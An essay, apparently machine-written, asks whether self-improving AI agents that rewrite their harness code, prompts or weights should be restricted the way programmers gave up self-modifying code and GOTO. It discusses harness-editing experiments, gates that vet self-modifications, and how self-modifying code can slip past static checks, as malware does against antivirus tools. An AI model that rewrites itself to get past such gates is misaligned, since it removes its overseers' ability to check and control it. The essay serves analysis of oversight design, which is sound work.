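# Restricting expressiveness to keep self-improving AI systems analyzable

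## Programs and agents that rewrite themselves

Self-modification means that a system changes the code, prompts or weights that determine its own later behaviour. Programs on the first electronic computers routinely altered their own instructions as they ran. Programmers later abandoned this technique almost everywhere, and most also abandoned the GOTO statement, which makes a computer jump to an arbitrary point in a program, because both made programs hard to reason about. Some AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, now rewrite the software that runs them. One response would be to restrict self-modification again, by limiting what an agent can write into itself, so that people can still work out beforehand what it will do.

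### Instructions as numbers

The wartime American machine ENIAC took its program from cables, plugs and switches. In 1946 Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann proposed a different design in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. A general-purpose machine has to store both the numbers it works on and the orders that direct the work. If the designers express the orders in a numerical code, and the machine can tell an order from a number, a single memory can hold both. This stored-program design lets the machine do arithmetic on an instruction in memory as it would on any other number.

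Suppose that 5 stands for "add to the running total" and that the next three digits give a memory location. The instruction 5200 then adds the number in location 200. A program can sum the hundred numbers in locations 200 to 299 with one such instruction by repeatedly carrying it out and then adding 1 to it, so that 5200 becomes 5201, then 5202, and so on. Burks and colleagues called changing an instruction in this way a "partial substitution", because only the location in it changes. Their example was interpolation in a table, where the entries needed are known only partway through the calculation. The program then writes their location into the instruction that will fetch them.

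Early computer designers relied heavily on programs that changed their own instructions. Haigh, Priestley and Rope found in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014) that in von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC, a program could end a loop, choose between two courses of action or step through a table only by changing an address inside an instruction. Von Neumann also limited such changes to the address: one bit in each word of memory marked the word as data or instruction, and a program that wrote to an instruction word could replace nothing else. Later designs, including one from his own group, removed this restriction. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, told a Harvard audience in 1947 that the technique was attractive because the machine wrote out every variation of an instruction, so its operator didn't have to.

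In a London lecture that same year, Alan Turing said that people wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions "provides the mechanism for this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* describes it as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

The jump comes from the same period. Burks and colleagues' machine normally went from the instruction in location *n* to the one in location *n* + 1. A "transfer" order sent it to a different location, either unconditionally or depending on the sign of a number. The unconditional transfer survived in later programming languages as GOTO.

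### The parts of an agent

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model continues a text plausibly. On its own it only produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when other software gives it a memory, tools and a loop. That software, an ordinary program called the harness, assembles a prompt, calls the model, finds an action in the reply (such as a shell command), executes it, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats.

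Gertler and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that does research in a web browser. Its harness lets it search and read without asking, confines it to certain sites and one project folder, and requires the user's approval before the agent signs in anywhere or uploads a file. The harness also checks that the pages the agent cites support its conclusions. Harnesses also affect how well agents perform. On a benchmark of mobile-app programming, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of the tasks in one harness and 12% in another. An agent trying to raise its scores therefore has a reason to edit its harness, even if its weights never change.

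For the purposes of self-modification, an agent has three parts: the weights, the prompt and memory, and the harness code. Many writers count prompts and memory as part of the harness, but they are separated here because a processor executes code while a model merely reads a prompt. A fifty-step limit in the harness code ends every run after fifty steps, whereas a model prompted to stop after fifty steps will probably do so. *Dalek* (2026) traces how agent researchers borrowed the idea of the stored-program computer. Its example is L2MAC, a system with a registry of instructions as its program storage, a store of files as its data storage and the language model as its processor. The comparison is limited because a processor does what its instructions specify, and nobody can guarantee that a model will.

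An agent, or the larger system it belongs to, can rewrite each of the three.

*Harness code.* Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started the model GPT-5.6 Sol on a 49-line harness: a short prompt, one tool for running commands and a bare loop. The model worked through 60 tasks. Then, in a fresh session on the same harness, it read the records of those runs and edited the code. The original harness copied the whole output of every command into the conversation, so a single long output could exceed the model's input limit and end the task. The model added a few lines to cut long outputs short. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that involves searching a large body of documents, the success rate rose from 34% with the original harness to 90% after five rounds of editing, by which time the harness had grown to 430 lines.

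Promptbreeder, which *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among its predecessors, evolves both the prompts that describe a task and the prompts that tell the model how to vary them. Xu's agent rewrites a form of memory, a file of notes on which edits worked, which of its earlier judgments were wrong, and what to try next. It reads the file at the start of each round of editing.

Changes to a model's weights usually come from a training program. *HELIX* (2026) describes a system, HarnessX v3, that edits its harness and trains its model in one loop. It uses reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights to make replies like the successful ones more likely. No one writes such a change line by line or can read it afterwards as a list of edits.

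Leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration, according to Gertler and colleagues. AI systems also help to build their successors. In September 2026 they led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, and OpenAI had largely automated the training of experimental models under human direction. However, Scribner (2026) judged in *What "RSI" means* that AI does not yet build better versions of itself without human guidance. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes some 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

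### What a language can say, and what a checker can tell

The expressiveness of a language can mean either which functions a programmer can compute in it or how directly the programmer can write them down. Burks and colleagues already distinguished the two. They thought it easy to show that a code adequate in principle exists, and chose among codes on practical grounds, such as simple equipment, speed and clarity in use. For example, leaving out the multiply instruction makes programs longer and slower but loses no functions, since repeated addition gives the same products. Leaving out every means of repeating an instruction, however, makes some functions impossible to compute.

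Whether a restriction removes function depends on what else the language offers. A ban on self-modification would have crippled the EDVAC of 1945, which had no other way to end a loop. The same ban removes no function from a machine that has a conditional jump and can step through memory without changing its own code.

A program is analyzable for a given property if a person or another program can establish in advance, with an acceptable amount of work, that its behaviour has that property. For example, if a calculator program has no instruction for reaching a network, a quick read through its instructions is enough to establish that it sends nothing over one. Establishing that its answers are right may be far harder, so the same program may not be analyzable for correctness.

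Static checking examines a program without running it, and run-time checking observes it as it runs. Xu's system does both before a new harness takes over. It checks the number of added lines against a limit that falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth, and it has the new harness complete one task with a dummy in place of the real model. A gate is a procedure, like this one, that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. If the new version passes, it runs the next round. Otherwise, the old version stays. Gates differ considerably in their criteria. Xu's gate doesn't compare scores, so a harness that works worse than its predecessor can pass. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, require that the changed code actually executes and that the new harness does no worse than the original on a set of tasks reserved for this comparison.

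A gate is sound if it never accepts something that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects something that has it. For the property "never uses the network", a sound gate rejects every program that ever uses the network, and a complete gate accepts every program that never does.

- A gate that rejects every program with a network instruction anywhere in its text is sound. It is not complete, because it also rejects a program whose network instruction sits in a branch that never runs.
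- A gate that runs the program for an hour and rejects it only if network traffic appears is complete. It is not sound, because the traffic may start in the second hour.

For programs in a general-purpose language, no automatic gate can accept every program that has a property like this one and reject every program that lacks it. The gate's designer therefore has to decide whether to tolerate wrong acceptances or wrong rejections.

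The text-reading gate is also sound only if the text it reads is the program that will run. Self-modification breaks this assumption. A program can contain no network instructions when the gate checks it, then calculate the number that encodes one, store it in memory and execute it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) states that software engineers avoid self-modifying code because they cannot control it, predict its behaviour or analyse its properties statically. Modern high-level languages typically prevent self-modification by keeping programs and data in separate areas.

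### The transfer argument

The case for restricting agents in the way that programmers once restricted themselves rests on four premises. Together they make up the transfer argument:

1. Giving up self-modifying code and free jumps made programs easier to analyse.
2. Programmers lost little of value by it.
3. Self-rewriting agents are hard to analyse for the same reason.
4. Developers can enforce a restriction on agents, and it will not cost so much that they drop it.

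The sections that follow test each premise. The argument needs all of them, and they could fail in different ways. The second depends partly on how much weight one gives to the cases where self-modification remained useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that also compares self-modifying agents with older self-modifying code, mentions just-in-time compilation, which generates fast machine code while a program is running. The third premise depends mostly on the words "for the same reason". An agent whose harness never changes still acts on the output of a model whose weights nobody can read like a program, so self-rewriting may be only one source of the difficulty, and perhaps a small one.

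Xu openly opposes the fourth premise and wants to give the model "maximal freedom to modify the harness", arguing that a list of permitted edits leaves no room for mechanisms its designers did not foresee. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a similar approach, keeping an archive of agents that rewrite their own code and selecting among them by benchmark results. Shah and Kathrotia lean toward restricting edits. In their experiments on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, editing one module at a time with a gate after each edit worked better than rewriting the whole harness. It also used a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for. Xu's experiment still limits the agent, which cannot change the layer that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. Xu advises anyone who deploys such a system to keep the safeguards outside the harness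 as well.

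## Why programmers gave up self-modifying code

On early stored-program computers, programmers used self-modifying code for some quite ordinary tasks. Two of its main uses were stepping through a list of numbers and returning from a subroutine to the place that had called it.

### A loop that edits its own add instruction

The table gives the full program that sums the hundred numbers in locations 200 to 299 by editing its own add instruction. The program is for an imaginary machine that does all its arithmetic in a single register, the accumulator. As before, the first digit of an instruction stands for the operation and the other three for a location. Location 050 holds the sum so far and starts at 0, location 051 holds 1, and location 052 holds 5300.

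| Location | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1050 | Load the sum so far into the accumulator |
| 101 | 5200 | Add the number in location 200 |
| 102 | 2050 | Store the result as the new sum |
| 103 | 1101 | Load the instruction in location 101 |
| 104 | 5051 | Add 1 to it |
| 105 | 2101 | Store it back in location 101 |
| 106 | 6052 | Subtract 5300 |
| 107 | 7100 | If the accumulator is negative, jump to location 100 |
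| 108 | 0000 | Stop |

On the first pass the machine adds the number in location 200 and changes the instruction in location 101 to 5201. Subtracting 5300 leaves −99, so the machine jumps back to location 100 and this time adds the number in location 201. On the hundredth pass 5299 becomes 5300, the subtraction leaves 0, and the machine stops. The add instruction also serves as the loop's counter, which saves a memory location.

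However, the program has changed by the time it stops. Location 101 now holds 5300. If someone sets the sum back to 0 and runs the program again, the machine adds whatever is in location 300, finds that 5301 − 5300 is not negative, and stops after one pass with a wrong answer. A list that runs to the end of memory causes a stranger fault. Adding 1 to 5999 gives 6000, which on this machine means "subtract the number in location 000". Von Neumann's rule of 1945, under which a program could change only the address in an instruction, would have prevented this second fault.

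Subroutines used the same trick to return. Kemp's *EDSAC, David Wheeler and the Cambridge Connection* describes how this worked on the EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge. Suppose the main program calls a subroutine from line 10. It jumps to the subroutine's first line with the number 11 in a register. The subroutine writes that number into its own last line, which becomes a jump to line 11. A later call from line 50 turns the same last line into a jump to line 51.

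Programmers also used self-modifying code to save space. *Self-modifying code, Function pointers & { Safety, Security}*, an online discussion of compilers, includes one contributor's example from IBM assembly language. A routine begins with an instruction that does nothing, followed by code that should run only once. That code overwrites the idle instruction with a jump, so later calls skip the one-time code. This takes five fewer bytes of memory and executes one fewer instruction than setting and testing a flag. In *self modifying code in OS's*, a set of newsgroup posts from the 1990s, Mashey recalls storing flags inside branch instructions on IBM's System/360 by switching the instructions between "always jump" and "never jump".

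### Index registers and call instructions

An index register is a small store inside the processor whose contents the machine adds to the address in an instruction when it executes that instruction. The add instruction stays "200 plus the index" throughout the run, and the program changes the index instead of the instruction. If the imaginary machine also had one instruction to add 1 to the index and another to jump back while the index is below 100, the loop would need three instructions per number instead of eight. The sum could stay in the accumulator, since the program would no longer need the accumulator to edit its own instructions.

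A call instruction does the same for subroutines. It saves the return address in a register or on a stack (a list from which the newest entry is taken first), and the subroutine's last instruction jumps to the saved address. The stack also lets a subroutine call itself. On the EDSAC, the inner call would have overwritten the outer call's return address.

For both of these uses, programmers gave up self-modifying code for something shorter and more general. This supports the second premise of the transfer argument, that they lost little, but it also makes the case unusual, because hardware designers had supplied a replacement.

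In principle, no computation requires self-modification. Touili and Ye (2019), in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code*, report that Bonfante and colleagues showed how to rewrite self-modifying programs as programs that don't change their own code. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, accept this for idealised machines but argue that it leaves out timing. On a modern processor, the version without self-modification takes a different amount of time to run, and a program that measures its own timing can detect the difference. They use this to make software harder to tamper with, but few other programs depend on such a property.

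### Which instruction will run?

A standard way to prove a program correct is to attach an assertion to each point in it, a statement that must be true whenever the machine gets there. The person doing the proof then shows, for each instruction, that if the assertion before it is true, running it makes the assertion after it true. These steps make up the proof of the whole program, which relies on the machine running the instructions as they appear in the listing.

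In the summing loop, a natural assertion to attach after location 101 is that the accumulator has just grown by the number in location 200. This is true on the first pass but generally false on the other ninety-nine, because the instruction in location 101 has changed by then. The proof can be repaired by stating that on pass *k*, location 101 holds 5199 + *k* and the accumulator grows by the number in location 199 + *k*. But the proof then has to treat part of the program as a variable and show that no other instruction ever stores anything in location 101. In a large program, a faulty store thousands of lines away could change what this instruction does, whereas it could corrupt only data if the code could not be modified.

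Touili and Ye give an example of a short program that hides a function call by modifying itself. One instruction pushes the number 9 onto the stack. Address 9 contains a call to CopyFileA, a Windows function that copies a file, but nothing in the listing jumps to that address, so a reader would conclude that the program never makes the call. However, another instruction overwrites one byte and turns "push 9" into "jump to 9", and the program then copies the file. Malware writers use self-modification extensively to hide suspicious calls from antivirus programs that look for them.

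Touili and Ye also worked out how much harder such programs are to check. They model a program as a finite set of positions, a stack, and rules for moving from one position to another. A self-modifying program also has rules that replace one rule with another, so the set of rules in force changes as it runs. One way to check it is to translate it into an ordinary program, with a separate position for every combination of an old position and a set of rules, and then use existing tools. But the number of possible sets doubles with every rule, so twenty rules allow about a million sets.

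Touili and Ye therefore wrote an algorithm that works on the self-modifying program directly, and in their experiments it was much more efficient than translating first. They applied it to 892 self-modifying malicious programs and detected several that well-known antivirus products had missed. However, their model only allows a rule to be replaced by another from a fixed, finite list, so the analyst has to know every possible replacement before the program starts.

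### Caches, shared copies and debugging

Programmers who never tried to prove anything about their programs had other reasons to give up self-modifying code. A programmer who examines memory after a crash may find 5247 in location 101, an instruction that appears nowhere in the listing. Any number of users can share a single copy of code that never changes, but two users cannot safely share the summing program, because each user's run would move the address forward for the other and both would miss numbers.

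Self-modifying code also causes problems for hardware designers. A simple processor that fetches an instruction, carries it out and then fetches the next can run such code without overhead. Faster processors fetch instructions well ahead of time, work on several at once, and keep copies of recent ones in an instruction cache, a small, fast memory. If a program changes an instruction in main memory, the cache may still hold the old version, and the processor may run that one. Even someone who inspected main memory at the right moment would then be wrong about which instruction runs.

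Mashey, who had worked on this problem for the MIPS R2000 processor, explains that a chip that starts four instructions at a time and handles each in four steps could have sixteen in progress when one of them changes. Either the hardware has to check every write to memory against all of them, or the program has to signal the change and wait. Changing a single word could take hundreds of clock cycles. On early R2000 systems, a program could clear stale instructions from the cache only by running through 4,096 consecutive words of other instructions. The problem is worse on computers with several processors, because each has a cache that may hold the old version. Mashey advised programmers, "Don't do self-modifying code", and told them to be careful even when generating new code.

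Tools that translate programs as they run face the same problem in software. Bruening (2004) describes one that keeps translated copies of a program's code and has to detect when the original changes. Normally it write-protects the original's memory and catches any attempt to alter it. This doesn't work when the instruction that writes is in the same block of memory as its target. The tool then has to compare each piece of code with a saved copy before running it, and check after every write whether the piece has altered itself. Bruening says these checks add a lot of overhead and reserves them for self-modifying programs.

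### W^X

Buffer overflow attacks gave operating-system designers another reason to keep code and data apart. The attacker sends a program more input than it has reserved memory for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite a return address. If the input contains valid instructions and the new return address points to them, the program executes them.

W^X, short for "write xor execute", is the rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable but not both. A page is a block, often 4,096 bytes long, with its own permissions. The processor enforces the rule by halting any program that tries to write to an executable page or run instructions from a writable one. Under W^X, the summing loop fails on its first pass, when it tries to store 5201 among its own instructions. The attacker's input fails as soon as the processor jumps to it.

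W^X guarantees an analyst that a page's instructions will not change while the page remains executable. It places no limits on what those instructions do, so it cannot stop an attacker who gets the program to run its existing instructions in a harmful order.

Myreen points out in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, however, that operating systems let programs change the permissions of their own pages. A program can write instructions into a writable page, ask the operating system to make the page executable instead, and then jump to it. The operating system can record or refuse the request. Under W^X, a program therefore has to create code deliberately, whereas before, any store instruction could do it by accident. Mashey had argued for something similar because of caches, proposing that a program that writes code should call a system function to inform the operating system. The permissions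 of an agent that writes its own tools could be separated in a similar way.

### What survived

Programmers did not ban self-modifying code. Mashey noted that operating systems such as UNIX and VMS generally kept a program's code read-only, but that many real applications still generated code as they ran or loaded it from elsewhere.

The most important kind of self-modifying code still in use is the just-in-time (JIT) compiler. Java programs usually arrive as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine, and a JIT compiler translates them into the real processor's instructions while the program is running. Myreen traces the idea to John McCarthy's 1960 paper on the language LISP and considers it vital for competitive implementations of languages such as Java and C#. According to John Reiser, whose graphics code for Bell Labs terminals in the early 1980s was a celebrated example of code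 generation, the technique commonly made programs several times faster where it could be used. A complete ban would have slowed these applications considerably.

Many JIT compilers only add new code, but some also rewrite code that has already run. Myreen built one that translates as little as possible at the start. Where the bytecode has a jump, the compiler first writes a call to its own code generator. When the program reaches that call, the generator translates the instructions at the jump's destination, if it hasn't already, and overwrites the call with a direct jump to the translation. Calls on branches that the program never takes stay as they are.

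Dynamic loading, in which a running program loads a file of compiled code and runs it, is also common. The Linux kernel replaces some of its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor it is running on.

In most of these cases, a few specialists do the dangerous part. Java programmers, for example, never handle the instructions that the JIT compiler generates. Even the specialists find it difficult. Dennis Ritchie, the creator of C, wrote in reply to Mashey that Bell Labs had repeatedly taken up the idea and dropped it, and that Reiser's code had bugs nobody could quite work out how to fix. He added that an elegant solution for one processor could be hard to keep working on the next.

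The eval function is less confined. In languages such as Python and JavaScript, any programmer can pass eval a piece of text to run as a program. The text can come from a calculation, a file or a user, so a reader of the original program may have no way of knowing what eval will run. The CopyFileA example showed the same problem at a lower level. W^X doesn't prevent it here, because an interpreter can run the new text without writing to any executable page.

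### Proofs about code that changes

Proof methods generally assumed that code stays fixed, and few researchers tried to drop that assumption. Myreen credits the first attempt to Gerth, who in 1991 treated the whole program as data and proved a few small examples correct in a toy language. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg extended the approach to real machine languages in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). They treated code as an ordinary data structure that a program can change, and reasoned about it with separation logic, a method for proving something about one part of memory without considering the rest.

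In their system, several blocks of code can belong to the same address, and each may or may not be present at a given moment. The proof has to show that one of those blocks is present whenever the machine starts to execute at that address. For location 101 of the summing loop, the blocks would be the hundred instructions from 5200 to 5299. Each has its own assertions, which never go out of date because they belong to a particular instruction rather than to a line in a listing.

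Cai and colleagues used this logic to verify many small programs for MIPS processors and 16-bit x86 processors, some of which generated code as they ran. They wrote the proofs in Coq, a program that checks every step mechanically, and the verified programs run on standard x86 hardware or a MIPS simulator. None was a complete JIT compiler. Myreen also notes that they left the instruction cache out of their model and proved partial correctness, which means that a program's result is right if it finishes, but it might never finish. Touili and Ye object that the method requires annotating each program by hand with the statements that stay true as it runs, and Myreen considers the approach very labour-intensive for anything large.

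In 2010 Myreen verified two JIT compilers, in what he believed was the first such proof for realistic x86 code. His model includes an instruction cache that may be out of date, and he proved that the compilers finish whenever the bytecode program does. The compiled code took 0.128 seconds to find the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000, about the same as an optimised C program. Both compilers keep their output in memory that is writable and executable at once. W^X forbids this, but Myreen's proof makes it safe here.

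The two compilers also give a rough measure of how much work self-modification adds to a proof. Both accept the same eight-instruction bytecode, and Myreen verified both with the same logic. One translates the whole program before running it and then makes no further changes, and its proof took 1,231 lines. The other overwrites its own calls, as described above, and its proof took 2,550 lines, which is about twice as long but still feasible. Part of the difference comes from the table it keeps of what it has already translated, rather than from self-modification. Both proofs also rely on more than 8,000 lines of earlier work on x86 instructions and proof automation.

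*Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) reports that there are still few ways to prove self-modifying programs safe, although security-critical software such as hot patchers, which repair programs while they run, relies on self-modification. The paper presents a tool for proving properties of code that changes parts of its own instructions. It includes a full proof for one toy program and a sketch of one for a realistic hot patcher.

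The first premise of the transfer argument therefore holds in a modest form. Fixed code is easier to analyze, but code that changes can still be analyzed, and the difficulty depends on how freely it can change. Myreen could prove things about instructions that didn't exist yet because his generator could write only a handful of patterns, one for most bytecode instructions and two for each jump. A language model that edits its own harness in a general-purpose language has no such list of patterns, and nobody could write Myreen's proof for it without first restricting its edits to a similar list.

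## What the case against GOTO established

A program whose instructions never change can still be hard to follow if it can jump from any line to any other. In *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968), Dijkstra argued that language designers should remove GOTO from every high-level language, though perhaps not from machine code. Niklaus Wirth, who edited the journal that received the paper, printed it as a letter to speed up publication and retitled it *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*. In a later account that Wordyard (2006) reprints, Dijkstra regretted that many people who cited the letter had read only the title.

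### Coordinates for a running program

Dijkstra began by remarking that a programmer's real subject is the process that happens when the program runs, and that the text is only a means to it. But people are good at grasping static relations and rather bad at picturing processes that unfold in time, so programmers should make the correspondence between the text and the process as simple as they can.

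Dijkstra imagined stopping a program at an arbitrary moment and asked what one would have to record to bring a second run to the same point. A position in the text is enough for a plain list of instructions, even one with "if" statements. With subroutines, one needs a list of positions, one for each call that has not yet finished. With loops, one also needs the number of the current pass through each loop. These positions and pass numbers work as coordinates, and their values follow from the program's text and the run rather than from the programmer's choice.

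A reader needs such coordinates because a variable's value means little unless the reader knows how far the program has got. Dijkstra's example was a variable *n* that counts the people in a room. After someone walks in but before the program adds 1, *n* is one too low.

The following program does this count. A bell rings each time someone arrives and once more at closing time. Someone may already be waiting when the program unlocks the door.

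```
 1  unlock the door
 2  n = 0
 3  if someone is already waiting, goto 6
 4  wait for the bell
 5  if it is closing time, goto 9
 6  let one person in
 7  n = n + 1
 8  goto 4
 9  lock the door
10  print n
```

Without GOTO, it becomes two lines longer:

```
 1  unlock the door
 2  n = 0
 3  if someone is already waiting:
 4      let one person in
 5      n = n + 1
 6  wait for the bell
 7  while it is not closing time:
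 8      let one person in
 9      n = n + 1
10      wait for the bell
11  lock the door
12  print n
```

If the second program stops just before line 9 on the third pass through the loop, the bell has rung three times, someone has just come in, and *n* is one too low. Now suppose the first program stops just before line 7, having reached that point for the third time. The bell has rung three times if nobody was waiting at the start, but only twice if somebody was, because the jump in line 3 goes into the middle of the repeated lines. A reader has to trace all three jumps to find this out. That is easy in ten lines, but in a program of several thousand lines a jump to line 6 could be anywhere.

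Dijkstra conceded that the number of actions since the program started is always available as a coordinate, but he called it "utterly unhelpful", and the example shows why. If each line counts as one action, *n* is one too low after actions 4, 9, 14 and so on if someone was waiting, and after 6, 11, 16 and so on if not. In most programs, the pattern would be even less regular.

Free jumps also complicate proofs that attach an assertion to each point in a program. Ramshaw, in *Eliminating go to's while Preserving Program Structure* (1988), noted that a program can enter a structured statement, such as a loop or an "if", only at its beginning. An assertion placed after a label, however, must be true for every jump to that label.

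Dijkstra's letter contains no data. It opens with his observation that worse programmers use more GOTOs, and the rest is reasoning. *Notes on Avoiding "GO TO" Statements* (Knuth and Floyd, 1970) likewise attributed the growing dislike of GOTO to the idea that programs without it are easier to read and to prove correct.

### The price of removing every jump

Programmers could give up GOTO only if they could still write every program they needed without it. Dijkstra cited a 1966 result by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini that seemed to guarantee this. The result, as stated in *The Böhm–Jacopini Theorem Is False, Propositionally* (Kozen and Tseng, 2008), is that any deterministic flowchart program is equivalent to a "while" program, one built from sequences, "if" statements and "while" loops.

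Leroy (2024), in *The birth of control structures*, gives a short proof of a stronger version, in which a single loop is enough:

1. Divide the program into blocks that end in a jump, and number them. The number 0 stands for the end of the program.
2. Add a variable, *pc*, that holds the number of the next block. Replace each jump, such as "goto 6", with an assignment, such as "*pc* = 6".
3. Put all the blocks inside one loop, which runs whichever block *pc* indicates and stops when *pc* is 0.

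Böhm and Jacopini's own proof is more complicated and produces several loops. Leroy, following the computer scientist David Harel, credits the one-loop version to a 1967 letter by D. C. Cooper and the idea behind it to Stephen Kleene's 1936 work.

The ban on GOTO therefore limits how programs can be written but not what they can compute, unlike some of the language restrictions discussed later. But the proof also shows how little a ban can achieve. The one-loop version of the room program contains no GOTO, yet a reader still has to know the value of *pc* to tell what happens next, and any block can set *pc* to select any other block. Dijkstra advised against such mechanical translation because the result would be no clearer than the original. A gate that only searched an agent's code for the word "goto" would accept the translated program.

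Better translations keep more of the original program, and Ramshaw compared what they require. Some use a multi-level exit, a statement that leaves several nested loops at once.

| What the translator may do | What the language must offer | Programs it can translate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a variable | "If" and one "while" loop | All |
| Copy code, but add no variables | Loops with multi-level exits | All |
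| Neither | Loops with multi-level exits | Those in which every loop has a single entrance |

If the language has only "if" and "while", copying is not always enough. Knuth and Floyd found programs that then need an extra variable.

The loop in the first room program has two entrances, at lines 4 and 6, so its jumps can't be removed without some drawback. The second version repeats code, since its lines 4 and 5 are the same as its lines 8 and 9. Anyone who later changes how the program counts people has to remember to change both copies. "Wait for the bell" also appears twice, but that is because a "while" loop tests its condition only at the start of each pass. A language that allowed an exit from the middle of a loop would make that copy unnecessary.

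### Knuth's reply and the compromises

Donald Knuth replied in 1974 with a survey, *Structured Programming with go to Statements*. He thought programmers should discuss program structure rather than the elimination of GOTO. *Premature optimisation* (2019), a set of reading notes on the survey, quotes his remark that people tend to set an easily understood quantitative goal instead of working directly for a qualitative one. Knuth also quoted Dijkstra, who denied being "terribly dogmatical" about GOTO and worried that others were making a religion of it.

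One of Knuth's examples, which Leroy presents in modern code, stores a value under a key in a table. The program calculates a starting slot from the key and moves along until it finds either that key or an empty slot. It then writes the value there, along with the key if the slot was empty.

```
     repeat:
         if slot i is empty, goto new
         if slot i holds the key, goto old
         i = next slot
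new: write the key in slot i
old: write the value in slot i
```

This version contains each step once and repeats no test. With a "while" loop, the program has to check again afterwards whether the slot is empty, because the loop could have ended for either reason. A statement that leaves the loop early avoids the repeated test, but the line that writes the value then has to appear twice.

Knuth also used GOTO for speed. *Revisiting Knuth's “Premature Optimization” Paper* (Probably Dance, 2025) works through Knuth's search for an item in a list. The program first puts a copy of the item at the end of the list, so the search always finds a match and never has to check whether it has passed the end. Knuth then made each pass through the loop examine two entries instead of one, using a GOTO to start the first pass partway through.

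Many later languages provided special statements for the most useful jumps. "Break" leaves a loop, "continue" starts its next pass, and "return" leaves a subroutine from any point. In Java, a labeled "break" can exit several nested loops at once. Exceptions move execution from where an error occurs to the code that handles it. Modula-2, Eiffel, Python and Java have no GOTO at all.

Leroy explains why early exits are a good compromise. Programs built from conditionals, loops, "break", "continue" and "return" never contain a loop with two entrances. Conversely, any program whose loops all have one entrance can be written without GOTO, extra variables or copied code if the language has multi-level exits. Early exits therefore gave programmers back almost every kind of jump, but not the jump into the middle of a loop. They also meet Dijkstra's condition for new constructs, which was that a reader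 must still be able to describe the program's progress in coordinates the programmer doesn't control.

C has no exceptions, and its programmers still use GOTO to handle errors. Suppose a function opens a file, reserves some memory and then does its work. The function ends with three labelled steps: free the memory, close the file, return. It jumps to the first step if the work fails, to the second if it could not reserve the memory, and to the third if it could not open the file. Each piece of clean-up code appears once. Without GOTO, programmers would typically have to repeat it at every point where something can fail. Nearly 20,000 functions in version 2.6.34 of the Linux kernel contain a GOTO, and Linus Torvalds and other kernel developers have defended its careful use.

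The transfer argument's second premise, that programmers lost little of value, therefore holds up well for GOTO. They could still compute every function they could before, and later languages restored most of the convenient ways of writing those functions.

### GOTO in C programs on GitHub

In *An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories* (2015), Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues examined how programmers use GOTO. They collected about 2.15 million C files from 11,627 projects and found a GOTO in 11% of the files. They then drew 384 of the files that contained one at random, picked one function with a GOTO from each, and classified its jumps by hand.

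| Use or property of GOTO | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Handling errors | 80% |
| Cleaning up before the function ends | 40% |
| Leaving a loop | 10% |
| Building a loop | 9% |
| Jumping again from code under another jump's label | 6% |
| Jumping forward in the text | 90% |
| Jumping backward in the text | 14% |

The shares overlap because a function can use GOTO in several ways, and each share has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Only 6% of the functions contained spaghetti code, the tangled code that Dijkstra feared. In 62% of the functions, however, several jumps led to the same label, so a reader looking at that label can't tell which jump the program took.

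Nagappan and colleagues studied whether GOTO does harm by examining bug fixes made to six large projects, including the PostgreSQL database and the image editor GIMP, in the 180 days after a release. The projects contained more than 13,000 GOTOs. Of 533 bug fixes, only about a dozen removed or altered a GOTO, all in two of the projects. The researchers read those fixes and found that the GOTO had not caused any of the bugs. They concluded that GOTO does not appear to be harmful in practice.

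They also found that bug fixes changed similar proportions of GOTO and "if" statements in five projects. For GIMP, they reported a higher proportion for GOTO, which is hard to reconcile with their count of no changed GOTOs there.

These results are about a GOTO that was already restricted. In C it cannot leave its function, and most programmers used it in a few conventional patterns, although no compiler required them to. Nagappan and colleagues could not say whether programmers followed these patterns because of Dijkstra's advice. Their method would also miss bugs that developers fixed before release, and jumps that only made code slower to understand. The study is good evidence that disciplined jumps do little damage, but it barely tests Dijkstra's claim about undisciplined ones.

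### Who has to read the program?

Dijkstra's premise about static relations and unfolding processes concerns human minds, but his argument does not rest entirely on it. He wrote that the need for coordinates "seems to be inherent to sequential processes", so it should apply to any reader.

A language model may not share people's difficulty in following jumps. It could trace thousands of them without getting tired, run the program, or translate it into structured code before reading it. But it has learned to read code largely from programs that people wrote for one another, so it may do worse on tangled ones. Only experiments could settle this. Tracing a run, however, shows only what happens in that run. To show that the room program always prints the right number, a person or a model needs a statement that is true at a particular point in the loop on every pass, such as "*n* equals the number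 of people in the room".

A proof checker needs the same statement, but its work doesn't depend on how the text looks. Ramshaw remarked that two programs with the same tests and actions, connected in the same way, are essentially identical to the part of a compiler that generates machine code. Replacing a GOTO with an equivalent "break" helps human readers but makes no difference to a tool that works at this level. A loop with two entrances makes more work for the tool because the proof has to cover both, but a checker can handle this mechanically once someone has supplied the assertions.

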